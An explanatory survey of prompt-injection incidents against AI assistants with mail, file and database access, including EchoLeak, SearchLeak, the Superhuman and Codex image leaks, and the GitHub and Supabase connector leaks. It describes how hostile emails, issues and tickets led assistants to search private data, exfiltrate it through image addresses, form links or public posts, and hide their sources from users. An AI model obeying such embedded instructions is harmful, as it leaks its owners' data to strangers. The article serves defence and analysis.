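# Incidents in which AI assistants with broad write access and wide external reading were exploited

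## How outside text can take over an assistant that can act

AI assistants are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser, a folder of files or a payment service. They are usually called "agents" when no person approves each step. Many assistants have write access, which is permission to change things or send them out, for example by answering mail, editing files, publishing code or moving money. Many also read untrusted content, meaning text or images that someone other than the owner could have created, such as incoming messages, web pages and shared documents. Having both creates a security problem, because a stranger who cannot log in to the owner's accounts may still be able to put text where the assistant will read it. If the assistant acts on that text, the stranger can use the owner's permissions.

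### One sequence of text

Most of the trouble follows from how these programs feed text to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the owner's request. It converts the prompt into tokens (numbers that stand for words or pieces of words) and sends them to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces an answer.

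Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the day's mail. After one tool call, the prompt contains the owner's sentence and perhaps forty emails, nearly all by other people, and the model picks its next action based on all of this text. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, traces the weakness of current agents to this "unified input". Each new request in a conversation also goes to the model with the earlier messages and tool results, so an email the assistant read at nine can still affect how it handles an unrelated request at noon.

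Designers mark the source of each item in the prompt with a role, such as system, developer or user, which indicates how much weight the item should have. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks these sources. OpenAI's rules come first, then developers' instructions, then the user's, then defaults that context can override. Tool outputs and quoted text come last, under the heading "No Authority", and the model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them.

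A hostile email would be harmless to a model that always applied this ranking, but the ranking is a target for training, and OpenAI states in the same document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the specification. Nothing in a language model's architecture enforces the ranking either. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this point by comparison with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A programmer can send a database its command and a visitor's input separately, and the database engine will then never run the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them.

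In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how role labels affect models' internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from a model's activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to text whose style didn't match its label, and found that style mostly outweighed the label. In three of the models, the classifier gave text written in a user's style but labeled as a tool result a 79% to 88% probability of being user text.

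The same measure predicted what agents did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the confusion of roles was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, and a skilful attack might both imitate a user well and persuade well for some other reason. But Ye and colleagues also ran an experiment with text that imitated a different role. They kept the argument of each passage and reworded it to remove the imitated style. Success fell from 61% to 10%, which is hard to explain unless the style itself accounts for much of the effect.

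Models don't obey every instruction they come across. In one of the same tests, conventional attacks failed at least 98% of the time against all but one model. There are competing explanations for why they failed. A model might disregard a hostile instruction because it registers the text as a tool result, which would protect it whatever the wording. Or it might recognize wording that resembles attacks from its training, in which case new wording could get past it. Ye and colleagues think current models rely on the resemblance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) is at least consistent with this. It reports that more than 400 participants, who were free to keep rewording their attacks, made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack on each of 13 leading models, though the models differed sharply in how many attacks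 succeeded.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them. Willison (2022) named it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside showed that a line inside a text for translation could make the model drop the translation and do something else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never interacts with the assistant but plants instructions in material it will retrieve. They also foresaw mail assistants that read a hostile message, look up private data and send it out.

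Indirect prompt injection is the kind that matters for an assistant with permissions. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV, knowing that a recruiter will have a model score it. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to produce something its maker forbids. In an indirect injection, the user has done nothing unusual and is the victim.

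The underlying problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics for the company, so it had permission to write in its home directory, where the company kept its billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

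Every component had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the customer and the company, with "no way to keep them apart". An assistant with access to a mailbox is in the same position. It holds the owner's permissions, a stranger's email takes the place of the file name, and the mail server receives a valid login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise says that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised, so companies' security teams must also verify whom the agent is acting for.

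Hardy's remedy was to make the compiler present a specific permission for each file it writes, and to make the customer supply the permission for the debugging output. The trick then fails because the customer has no permission for the billing file. David C argues that language models differ here, and calls them "inherently confusable". The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, but a model's next action is computed from the whole prompt at once, and nobody can identify which sentence it is acting on. Designers can still use ordinary software to enforce limits like Hardy's around the model.

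### Two rules about permissions

Since nobody can guarantee that a model will disregard a hostile instruction, two widely cited rules start from what the assistant has permission to do. The older is the lethal trifecta, which Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, defines as the combination of three capabilities in one assistant:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, by any mechanism through which an attacker's text or images could reach the model;
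- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

With all three, an attacker can supply the instruction, have the assistant fetch the data, and receive it. If any one is missing, the theft fails. The third, a way to send data out, is the easiest to overlook. An assistant can leak data just by loading an image from an address the attacker chose, since the address itself can contain the stolen words. A link that the owner clicks can leak data in the same way. Owners can also combine all three capabilities by accident when they add connectors, which let an assistant use outside services, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each connector brings some of the capabilities, and a mail connector can bring all of them.

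The trifecta covers only data theft, so it leaves out other harms, such as an agent deleting its owner's files or paying a stranger's invoice. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these as well. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs (A), having access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and being able to change state or communicate externally (C). Changing state means altering anything outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or an account balance. If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent.

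| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Untrusted content | A: untrustworthy inputs |
| What is within reach | Private data | B: sensitive systems or private data |
| Way to do harm | Communication that could carry data out | C: changing state or communicating externally |
| Harm in view | Data theft | Data theft and harmful actions |
| If all three are present | Avoid the combination | Supervise, or start a new session |

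The session matters because a new one begins with an empty prompt, without the hostile text. Meta also allows an agent to change its pair partway through. For example, it might browse the open web with no access to anything private, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before opening the company's internal systems. Any hostile text it picked up on the web is still in the prompt, but the agent can no longer send the data out.

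In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule as an improvement on the trifecta. Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as safe, but Willison objected in an addition to the post that this combination can do harm even when the agent can't reach anything private. For instance, an agent that reads strangers' comments and can edit a public web page could deface the page. The page could be counted as a "sensitive system", which would give the agent all three properties, but then the rule depends heavily on what its user chooses to call sensitive. Meta says the rule is meant to prevent the "highest impact consequences" and warns that a design can satisfy it and still fail.

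### An inbox assistant, one permission at a time

An invented case shows how much depends on the assistant's permissions. The owner of a small building firm has an assistant for her mailbox, and an attacker sends her an email containing instructions for the assistant. We assume the model follows them. The email's wording can be the same at each stage.

At first the assistant can only read the mailbox and show her a summary. The email can corrupt that summary. It might leave out a supplier's warning, describe a false invoice as approved, or give the attacker's telephone number as the bank's. She may act on any of these, but the assistant can do nothing further if the window only displays the summary. If the window also loads images from the web, the assistant has an unintended way to send data out. The attacker can have it include an image whose address contains a passage from another email,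 and the passage leaves the mailbox as soon as the summary appears on her screen.

Next she lets it write drafts. Now the email can cause the assistant to draft a message to the attacker with an old contract attached, or a polite reply to a real customer that is correct except for the bank account number. The Rule of Two allows this because she must approve each message before it is sent. How much that protects her depends on how carefully she reads. She would probably notice a draft to a stranger, but she could easily miss a wrong account number in the thirtieth draft of the day. Meta lists users blindly confirming warnings among the ways its rule can fail.

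Finally she lets it send without asking. The assistant now has all three parts of the trifecta and all three of Meta's properties, with no supervision. The email can make it search the mailbox for contracts and passwords, send them to the attacker and delete the sent copies. Security researchers call this zero-click, because the victim does nothing beyond ordinary use of the assistant. The attacker can also ask another service to reset her password, and the assistant will forward the reset message when it arrives. It can also write to her customers in her name, and if they have assistants too, those messages can pass the same instructions on to them. Greshake and colleagues described this kind of worm in 2023. CAISI has tested comparable tasks in simulated accounts. In one, the agent was to email out the owner's five largest files, delete the originals and send her a ransom demand.

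### Demonstrations and attacks in the wild

Evidence of attacks on real products comes from demonstrations and from attacks in the wild. In a demonstration, researchers attack a shipped product without a real victim, usually using their own accounts. In an attack in the wild, someone outside a research test attacks a real target. A demonstration shows that the product, as sold at the time, could be steered in that way. It gives little idea of how often the attack would work on other people, since the researchers choose what is in the mailbox and what the "victim" asks, and can keep trying until something works. It also does not show whether anyone else ever tried the attack. An attack in the wild shows that someone did, but how it worked is often less well documented because the logs belong to the victim or the vendor.

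The two grades differ a great deal in what they contain. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected public reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 that met their criteria. Researchers' demonstrations on shipped products made up 89 of them, and 76 of those were prompt injection. Another 72 caused harm in the wild, and only 2 of those were prompt injection. In 62 of the 72 there was no attacker at all: an agent had, say, deleted the wrong database while doing what its owner asked. (The remaining 38 incidents came from vendors' own evaluations and from threat reports about attack campaigns, so 2 is not a full count of attempts by real attackers.)

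The figure of 2 is also uncertain. Language models assigned the causes, and when Wang and colleagues had another model label the 72 incidents afresh, it agreed on the cause in 55. Still, labelling errors can't easily explain a gap of 76 to 2. Perhaps few attackers have tried so far, or few have succeeded. Successful thefts may also go undetected, since an owner notices a missing database within hours but may never learn that somebody has copied a mailbox. A catalogue of public reports is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

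## Email assistants that leaked mailboxes: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Superhuman

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers an employee's questions by searching what that employee can open, including the mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only people in the organisation can log in to it, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, found that an outsider could get private data out of it by sending an employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

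EchoLeak was a demonstration that Aim Labs reported privately to Microsoft. Ravia (2025) gave Aim Labs' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) later described each stage of the attack and the protection that failed there. They worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack, so the technical evidence comes from Aim Labs.

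### How the email reached the model

When an employee asks Copilot something, it searches for relevant material and adds the best matches, not the whole mailbox, to the model's prompt. The model writes its answer from those matches. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A hostile email therefore has no effect until the employee asks something for which the search selects it.

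Many such searches compare meanings instead of matching words. The software turns each passage into a list of numbers, like a position on a map where passages on similar subjects are close together, and retrieves the passages nearest to the question. A short email occupies one position, so few questions will land near it. Ravia's team assumed that Copilot worked roughly like this and wrote one very long email, which the software would cut into many passages. Each part opened as a guide to a common office subject, such as leave or training new staff, and repeated the instructions. In the team's tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't give a success rate.

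Although EchoLeak was zero-click, the employee still had to ask Copilot a question. Reddy and Gujral assume the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally in normal work, which is a reasonable assumption when the employer pays for it.

Microsoft's first protection was a classifier, a separate model that screens incoming material for prompt injections. The email got past it because Aim Labs had written the instructions as if for the human recipient, with no mention of AI or Copilot. Office mail is full of requests to gather documents and pass on details, so a filter that blocked them all would block a lot of real work. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections to train such a filter on. Ye and colleagues would expect new wording to get past the models themselves in much the same way.

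After retrieval, the stranger's text was in the same prompt as the company's documents. It contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt and write it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation leads the model to data from inside it. He compares it to an older weakness in ordinary software, which is in effect Hardy's confused deputy.

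An attacker could steal only what was in the prompt, which included the conversation so far, anything Copilot had fetched to answer the question, and background details such as the user's name. An employee who asked about a planned acquisition might therefore have exposed much more sensitive information than one who asked about parental leave.

### How the answer carried the data out

Copilot couldn't send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so the attacker needed another way to get data out. Aim Labs used the answer on the employee's screen.

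Chat assistants usually write their answers in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and images that the chat window displays as formatted text. If the model writes a link to an attacker's server and puts a password at the end of the address, a user who clicks the link sends the password to the attacker.

Microsoft had foreseen this, and Copilot removed links to outside sites before displaying an answer. But Markdown allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter caught only the usual one. Aim Labs had the model write the link in another form, which the filter missed. The attack now worked, but only if the employee clicked the link.

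With images, the user didn't need to click, because the browser requests each image as soon as it displays the page. The request contains the secret, so the server receives it even if it has no image to send back. The filter missed the alternative notation for images too.

The next protection, a Content Security Policy, did stop the attack for a while. Such a policy tells the browser where a web page may load things from. Copilot's contained an allowlist of permitted sources, and the browser refused to request images from any other server. The researchers then searched the permitted sources, most of them Microsoft's own, for a service that would fetch another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but the victim would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

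The researchers then found a route through Teams that needed no invitation. The employee's browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams fetched the attacker's address, which contained the secret. The policy covered only the browser's requests, so it did not block the one from Microsoft's server.

Copilot normally mentions the sources it uses, which might have alerted the employee. But the hostile email contained an instruction never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

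### The repair and the question of harm

Microsoft started repairs by April 2025 and completed them on its own servers in May, about four months after the report, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. In its advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and answered "No" to whether anyone had exploited it. Ravia also reports Microsoft's confirmation that no customers were affected. This is good evidence that Microsoft knew of no victims, but weaker evidence that there were none, because the attack was meant to look like a broken image.

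Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft began stripping images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content, and reportedly gave customers options to keep external messages out of some of Copilot's work. They would go further and have Copilot answer from internal sources by default, using outside mail only when the employee explicitly asks. With that default, Copilot would not have retrieved the EchoLeak email for most questions, but it would also miss a supplier's email that happened to contain the answer. They also published a grid predicting which defences would block which stages of the attack, but they ran no experiments to test it.

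Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a production system and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison (2025), linking to Ravia's report, called it an extended variant of leaks already seen in "a dozen different products". Ravia's narrower claim holds up better. He writes that in the earlier demonstrations, either the user had to point the chatbot at a hostile page or the attacker could extract only very restricted data. EchoLeak only needed the user to ask an ordinary question on a suitable subject.

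### Superhuman: a summary that filled in a form

Superhuman is an email application with an assistant that can search and summarise the user's messages. The writing-software company Grammarly had recently acquired it when the security firm PromptArmor examined its products in December 2025. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack that, like EchoLeak, ends with the user's browser automatically loading an image, but takes much less work to carry out.

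The user in the test asked for a summary of recent mail, and the assistant gathered everything from the last hour, so the hostile email only had to arrive within that hour to be retrieved. PromptArmor had hidden its instructions in white text on a white background, but found that visible instructions would also work because the user didn't have to open the email.

The instructions presented the theft as a required step to let the user comment on the quality of the search results. They included the address of a form, which the assistant was to fill in with the contents of the emails it had just found. It was then to write the resulting address as an image.

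Superhuman also had a Content Security Policy, but it let the application load images from the Google address that hosts Google Docs. Google Forms uses the same address, and it lets the owner of a form create a link that submits answers already filled in. Willison (2026) identified this overlap as the root cause. A browser makes the same kind of request to submit one of these links as it does to fetch an image. When the browser tried to load such a link as an image, Google recorded the emails as a response to the form, where the attacker could read them. The attacker needed neither a server nor a relay of the kind Aim Labs had found in Teams.

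PromptArmor extracted the full contents of several sensitive emails in a single answer, and parts of more than 40 emails in another test. The messages included financial, legal and medical information. This was more than EchoLeak's demonstration extracted, partly because the request was for a summary of recent mail, which puts many unrelated private messages into the prompt together. PromptArmor doesn't report any attack on a real customer.

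PromptArmor found the same weakness in two related products, with very different consequences. Grammarly's document assistant could also display images that leaked data, but it appeared to process only the open document and the user's questions, so it would rarely handle untrusted text together with private data. Superhuman Go, a more general assistant, read web pages and connected to services such as Gmail, Outlook and the payment company Stripe. In PromptArmor's test, a user viewing a site of customer reviews asked whether anything in her email would help her answer the bad ones. A prompt injection in the page made the assistant leak quarterly financial figures from her mailbox through a one-pixel image.

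PromptArmor reported the main flaw on Friday 5 December. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed a first fix on Tuesday, followed by fixes for other products later in the month. PromptArmor reported further problems on 5 January 2026. Superhuman fixed those by 11 January, and the findings became public on 12 January.

The same method later worked on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the company had extended to everyday tasks such as sorting email. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how a hostile email made Codex output an image that again submitted the contents of other messages to a Google Form. PromptArmor reported this on 21 April 2026, more than three months after the Superhuman case became public. OpenAI has since fixed the vulnerability.

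### SearchLeak: the same exit from Copilot, a year later

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026), another way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through an image. The attack starts with a link to Microsoft's own site that opens Copilot's search page with a query already entered. Copilot treated the query as instructions, so one click made it search the victim's mailbox and write an email's title into an image address. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The allowlist permitted Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose image search then fetched the attacker's address, as Teams had done in EchoLeak. Leaking a title matters because titles of login messages often contain the security code. Microsoft's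 *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw "Critical", though it scored only 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim had to click. The advisory lists the flaw as fully mitigated and never exploited.

Unlike the email attacks, SearchLeak put its instructions where the user's own question belongs, and Copilot had no sign that somebody else had written them. A model that ignored every instruction in other people's emails, as OpenAI's ranking of sources requires, would still have followed the ones in SearchLeak.

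### Why no permission to send mail was needed

A developer who worries about stolen data will naturally have the program around the model hold any request to send email until the user approves it. That check would not have stopped these attacks, because the assistant never sent an email. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the image attacks on Superhuman and Codex, the data left in the final answer, which the user had asked for. The browser sent the data as part of displaying that answer.

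This makes the danger hard to see from a list of permissions. Someone deciding whether to let Copilot search her mailbox would have seen an assistant that could read her mail and reply on her screen. She could reasonably have concluded that it had only two parts of the lethal trifecta, but the third, a way to send data out, was in the chat window. Anyone applying Meta's Rule of Two likewise has to count what the chat window does with the model's output as well as what the model's tools can do.

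Developers have known about this channel for years. By the end of 2025, Willison's *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* had collected dozens of reports of prompt injections that took private data, and he describes images with data in their addresses as a common form. Developers can remove the channel without making the model better at resisting injections, for instance by never loading images in answers, but an application may have good reasons to load them, such as showing a picture from a shared document. Superhuman, and Microsoft in both Copilot cases, instead restricted the sources of images, and each time a service on the approved list passed the data on.

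### Leaks that did not use an image

Web pages load fonts as well as pictures. A talk at the DEF CON security conference in Singapore, which daily.dev summarises, showed that Copilot's preview of web content could leak data through the rules for loading fonts. Microsoft fixed the flaw in early 2026.

An assistant that reads web pages can send data out more directly, because requesting a page also sends its address to a server. PromptArmor used this against Superhuman's mail assistant, which could open any address when it searched the web for an answer. Injected instructions made the assistant add text from the user's inbox to an address on the attacker's server and then open it. The approved list for images didn't prevent this, since nothing had to appear on the screen. Most people would think of looking something up on the web as reading, and would probably allow it with less thought than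 they would give to permission to send.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), published in August, describes an attack that took the same route against Copilot Personal, the consumer version. UNU, the United Nations University, confirms that this chain did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's site, the attacker's prompt ran as soon as the page loaded. Copilot searched the victim's connected Gmail account, put what it found into a web address, and fetched that address as if to summarise the page. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. Varonis had learned of the undocumented setting that made the prompt run when Copilot described it while explaining why such an attack could not work. Varonis also showed that a hostile page could write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory, which would remain after a password change. It reported the flaws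 in December 2025, and Microsoft released fixes on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited them. The attack was Varonis' third one-click attack on a version of Copilot that year. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) had reported the first in January, which leaked personal details from the user's chat history and continued even after the user closed the chat.

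A flaw in Google's assistant Gemini could leak a user's data through their calendar. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, researchers at the security company Miggo sent the target an invitation with instructions in the event's description. The instructions had no effect until the target asked Gemini about their schedule. PointGuard AI's *Gemini Prompt Injection Exposes Calendar Data* explains that Gemini then read the description along with the other events. It created a new event containing a summary of the target's private meetings, which an attacker who could see that event could read. Google had already fixed the flaw when SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) covered it on 19 January. Unlike the assistants that leaked through images, Gemini used write access,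 but only to the user's own calendar. Even permission to add an event can expose private data, because other people may be able to read the event.

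## Coding and database assistants that published private data: GitHub and Supabase

Coding assistants usually have much more write access than calendar assistants. They edit files, query databases and publish code, and they often have to read what strangers have written about a project. In 2025 researchers demonstrated two attacks in which a stranger could make such an assistant give away its owner's private data, one through the official connector for GitHub and the other through the official connector for the database company Supabase.

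### A bug report that led to private repositories

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Each project has a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. Anyone can read a public repository, but only the owner and people the owner has admitted can read a private one. Strangers can file issues, which are posts that report bugs or ask for features, on a public project. A pull request is a proposal to change particular files, and it displays the new text for discussion. In a public repository, everyone can see that text as soon as the pull request is open, even if the owner never accepts the change.

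Programs log in to GitHub with a token, a string that works like a password. The owner chooses the token's permissions when she creates it, and can limit it to one repository or let it cover everything she can open. GitHub's connector uses a token to act through the owner's account, so an assistant that uses the connector can do whatever the token permits.

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, described an attack through this connector in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). They set up an account with a public repository for a simple Pac-Man game and several private repositories containing personal projects and information about the owner. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's assistant for personal computers, running the then-new model Claude 4 Opus.

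The attacker filed an issue on the game's page, worded as a suggestion for giving its author more recognition. When the owner asked Claude to look at the open issues, it read the hostile one and followed its instructions. It opened the private repositories, then wrote what it found into a pull request on the public game. The pull request, which anyone could read, named a private project and gave the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

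Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call unless she chooses "Always Allow". Invariant Labs argues that many users choose it and stop watching, but gives no figures. An owner who still received the confirmation requests would have had several chances to stop the attack. Most of the requests would have looked harmless, since she had connected the assistant to read her repositories. The one she needed to refuse was the request to open the pull request, which contained private details and would put them on a public page. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that checking every request becomes a burden for heavy users.

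Invariant Labs states that any agent using the connector is vulnerable, whatever the model, although its experiments focused on Claude Desktop and it doesn't report how often the attack worked. A token gives every model the same access, but a model may not follow the instructions in a hostile issue. In Wang and colleagues' prompt-injection group, 11 of the 12 replications caused no harm in their main runs on five current models.

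### A support ticket that came back with secrets

Supabase provides databases for applications, whose customers, staff and developers usually need to see different data. Row-level security is a set of rules that determine which rows of a table each user can read or change. For example, the rules can let a customer see only his own support tickets. Supabase also issues a key for an account called the service role, which is exempt from these rules so that developers can administer the whole database.

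The security company General Analysis used a help desk to demonstrate an attack. Willison (2025) quotes the company's description in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, and Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* lists what each participant could do. Customers could open tickets and add messages. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The developer used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and had connected it to the database through the service role.

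The attacker, posing as a customer, filed a ticket containing instructions for the assistant. When the developer asked Cursor to show the latest tickets, the assistant read the instructions, then read a table of integration tokens, which an application uses to log in to other services. It added the table's contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker could read by reloading the page. Stolen tokens can do more harm than a leaked salary, since whoever holds them may be able to use those other services in the application's name.

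Neither Willison nor Pomerium mentions whether the developer had to approve these steps. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), most programs of this kind, including Cursor, ask for approval before each tool call. A developer who read the requests would have had a fair chance of noticing this attack, because the assistant doesn't need to open a table of credentials to show a support ticket. But Supabase warns that part of a request may be off the screen.

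Willison points out that most earlier attacks of this type needed an owner who had combined several connectors. The Supabase connector supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta by itself, and *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Willison, 2025) had applied the same term to GitHub's connector. An owner who followed the advice about combining connectors carefully would still have been exposed after installing just one.

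### Why no access rule stopped the attacks

GitHub and Supabase check each request against the permissions of the account that makes it. Both assistants used their owners' credentials, so every request passed.

| Step | GitHub | Supabase |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker plants the text | Anyone may file an issue on a public repository | Customers may write in their own tickets |
| The assistant reads it | The owner may read her project's issues | The service role may read every ticket |
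| The assistant reads private data | The token covers the private repositories | The service role may read every table |
| The assistant writes the data out | The owner may open a pull request in her own repository | The service role may add a message to any ticket |
| The attacker collects it | Anyone may read a public pull request | Customers may read their own tickets |

The owner had never agreed to the whole sequence of actions that put private data where an outsider could read it, but the services had no rule about sequences. Reading a private file and opening a pull request are both ordinary actions, and a programmer might well do one after the other.

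Row-level security was still working in the Supabase case. When the attacker reloaded the page, the database correctly let him see the messages in his own ticket, one of which now contained the tokens. General Analysis says the service role bypasses row-level security, while Supabase insists that its connector does not "bypass" these protections and that they remain fully enforced. Supabase concedes that the connector had higher privileges in this case. The two accounts are compatible because the rules are enforced for everyone subject to them, but the service role is exempt, so they could not protect the table from the assistant.

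Hardy's compiler was dangerous because it could write in one directory that its customer could not, whereas the two assistants had all the access their owners had. If the GitHub token had covered only the game's public repository, the hostile issue could still have led the assistant to write nonsense there, but the assistant could not have read any private repository. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* likewise attributes the GitHub leak partly to overly broad token permissions.

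### Who was at fault

In a long online discussion of Invariant Labs' report, *GitHub MCP exploited*, programmers argued about who was at fault. Beurer-Kellner also took part. Many blamed the owner, saying that GitHub offers tokens limited to chosen repositories and that anyone who gives a model a broader token should expect it to use all of that access. A few did not consider the demonstration an attack. Others answered that a stranger with no access to the private repositories had obtained their contents, and that the owner who gave the model access was the victim.

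Beurer-Kellner agreed that overly broad tokens were part of the problem. But he wrote that people want general agents, which "do not have to be unlocked on a repository ...", so they grant wide access and trust the model. Several participants explained why they found narrow tokens hard to use. One counted 20 to 30 separate permissions on GitHub's form, and two admitted they had given up and used broad access. Another said Google's coding agent Jules had asked for access to all his repositories, so he created a second GitHub account with only the ones it needed. Someone then told him that he could have restricted Jules in GitHub's settings. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that broad tokens are common among people who know the risk.

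Some participants blamed the connector. One argued that it should never mix public and private repositories, and another suggested that it require the owner's approval before writing to a public one. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports that the attack used no bug in the connector, and Invariant Labs goes further, writing that GitHub "alone cannot resolve this vulnerability" through changes to its server. That claim seems too strong for the attack Invariant Labs demonstrated. The private text entered and left through the same connector, which could have blocked writes to a public repository after reading a private one. But Invariant Labs is right about the wider problem, because a connector can't control the assistant's other tools, and the text could also have left through one of those.

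Invariant Labs uses the model's mistake to argue against relying on models for protection. Claude 4 Opus had extensive safety training and still followed what its researchers considered a relatively simple injection. Several ready-made detectors also missed it. A better model would make the attack less likely to work, but a single failure would still expose everything an account-wide token covers.

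### What the companies changed

Invariant Labs recommended narrower permissions and a rule that an agent may use only one repository per session. Ordinary software around the model would enforce the rule by refusing any call to a second repository. This would have stopped the demonstration, because Claude had to go from the game's repository to the private ones. It would also prevent some legitimate work, such as updating a public library together with the private application that uses it. Invariant Labs sells a product that enforces such rules, and DevClass cautions that tools of this kind are not a complete fix.

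GitHub added several protections. In August 2025, it announced that it would check connector calls involving public repositories for secrets, which it described as a defence against prompt injection (GitHub, 2025). The check is meant to catch credentials, so it would probably have missed private details such as a salary or a plan to emigrate.

In December GitHub (2025) introduced an optional Lockdown mode, which hides from the assistant any text in public repositories written by people without push access, the permission to change a project's files directly. An assistant that tries to open a stranger's issue gets an error. This would have blocked Invariant Labs' attack, but it also keeps the assistant from helping with bug reports from ordinary users. DevClass had called an earlier proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude" for this reason. The same release removes hidden text from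 issues and pull requests by default, which would not have stopped an attack written in visible text. It also lets owners enable individual tools, so an owner who only wants summaries can leave out the one that opens pull requests.

Lockdown mode, a safeguard against a program acting on the wrong person's authority, later turned out to have a flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) explains that when one copy of the connector served several people, it ran everyone's Lockdown checks with the credentials of the first person to log in.

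GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a more flexible filter for GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run inside a project's build system. The filter ranks text by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has approved it. A maintainer can admit a stranger's issue by adding a label or an emoji reaction, so useful bug reports can still reach the agent, but somebody has to read each one first and notice if it is hostile. The system also labels data from private repositories, but GitHub Next acknowledges that the system does not yet stop that data from leaking into public ones. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported such a leak in July from one of these workflows.

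Supabase responded in a September 2025 post, whose author had at first wanted to dispute the demonstration's set-up on the grounds that a company with a security team would never have approved it. But many people now build applications alone with an AI assistant and work directly on the live database. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data through the connector. It had tried surrounding query results with instructions not to follow any commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

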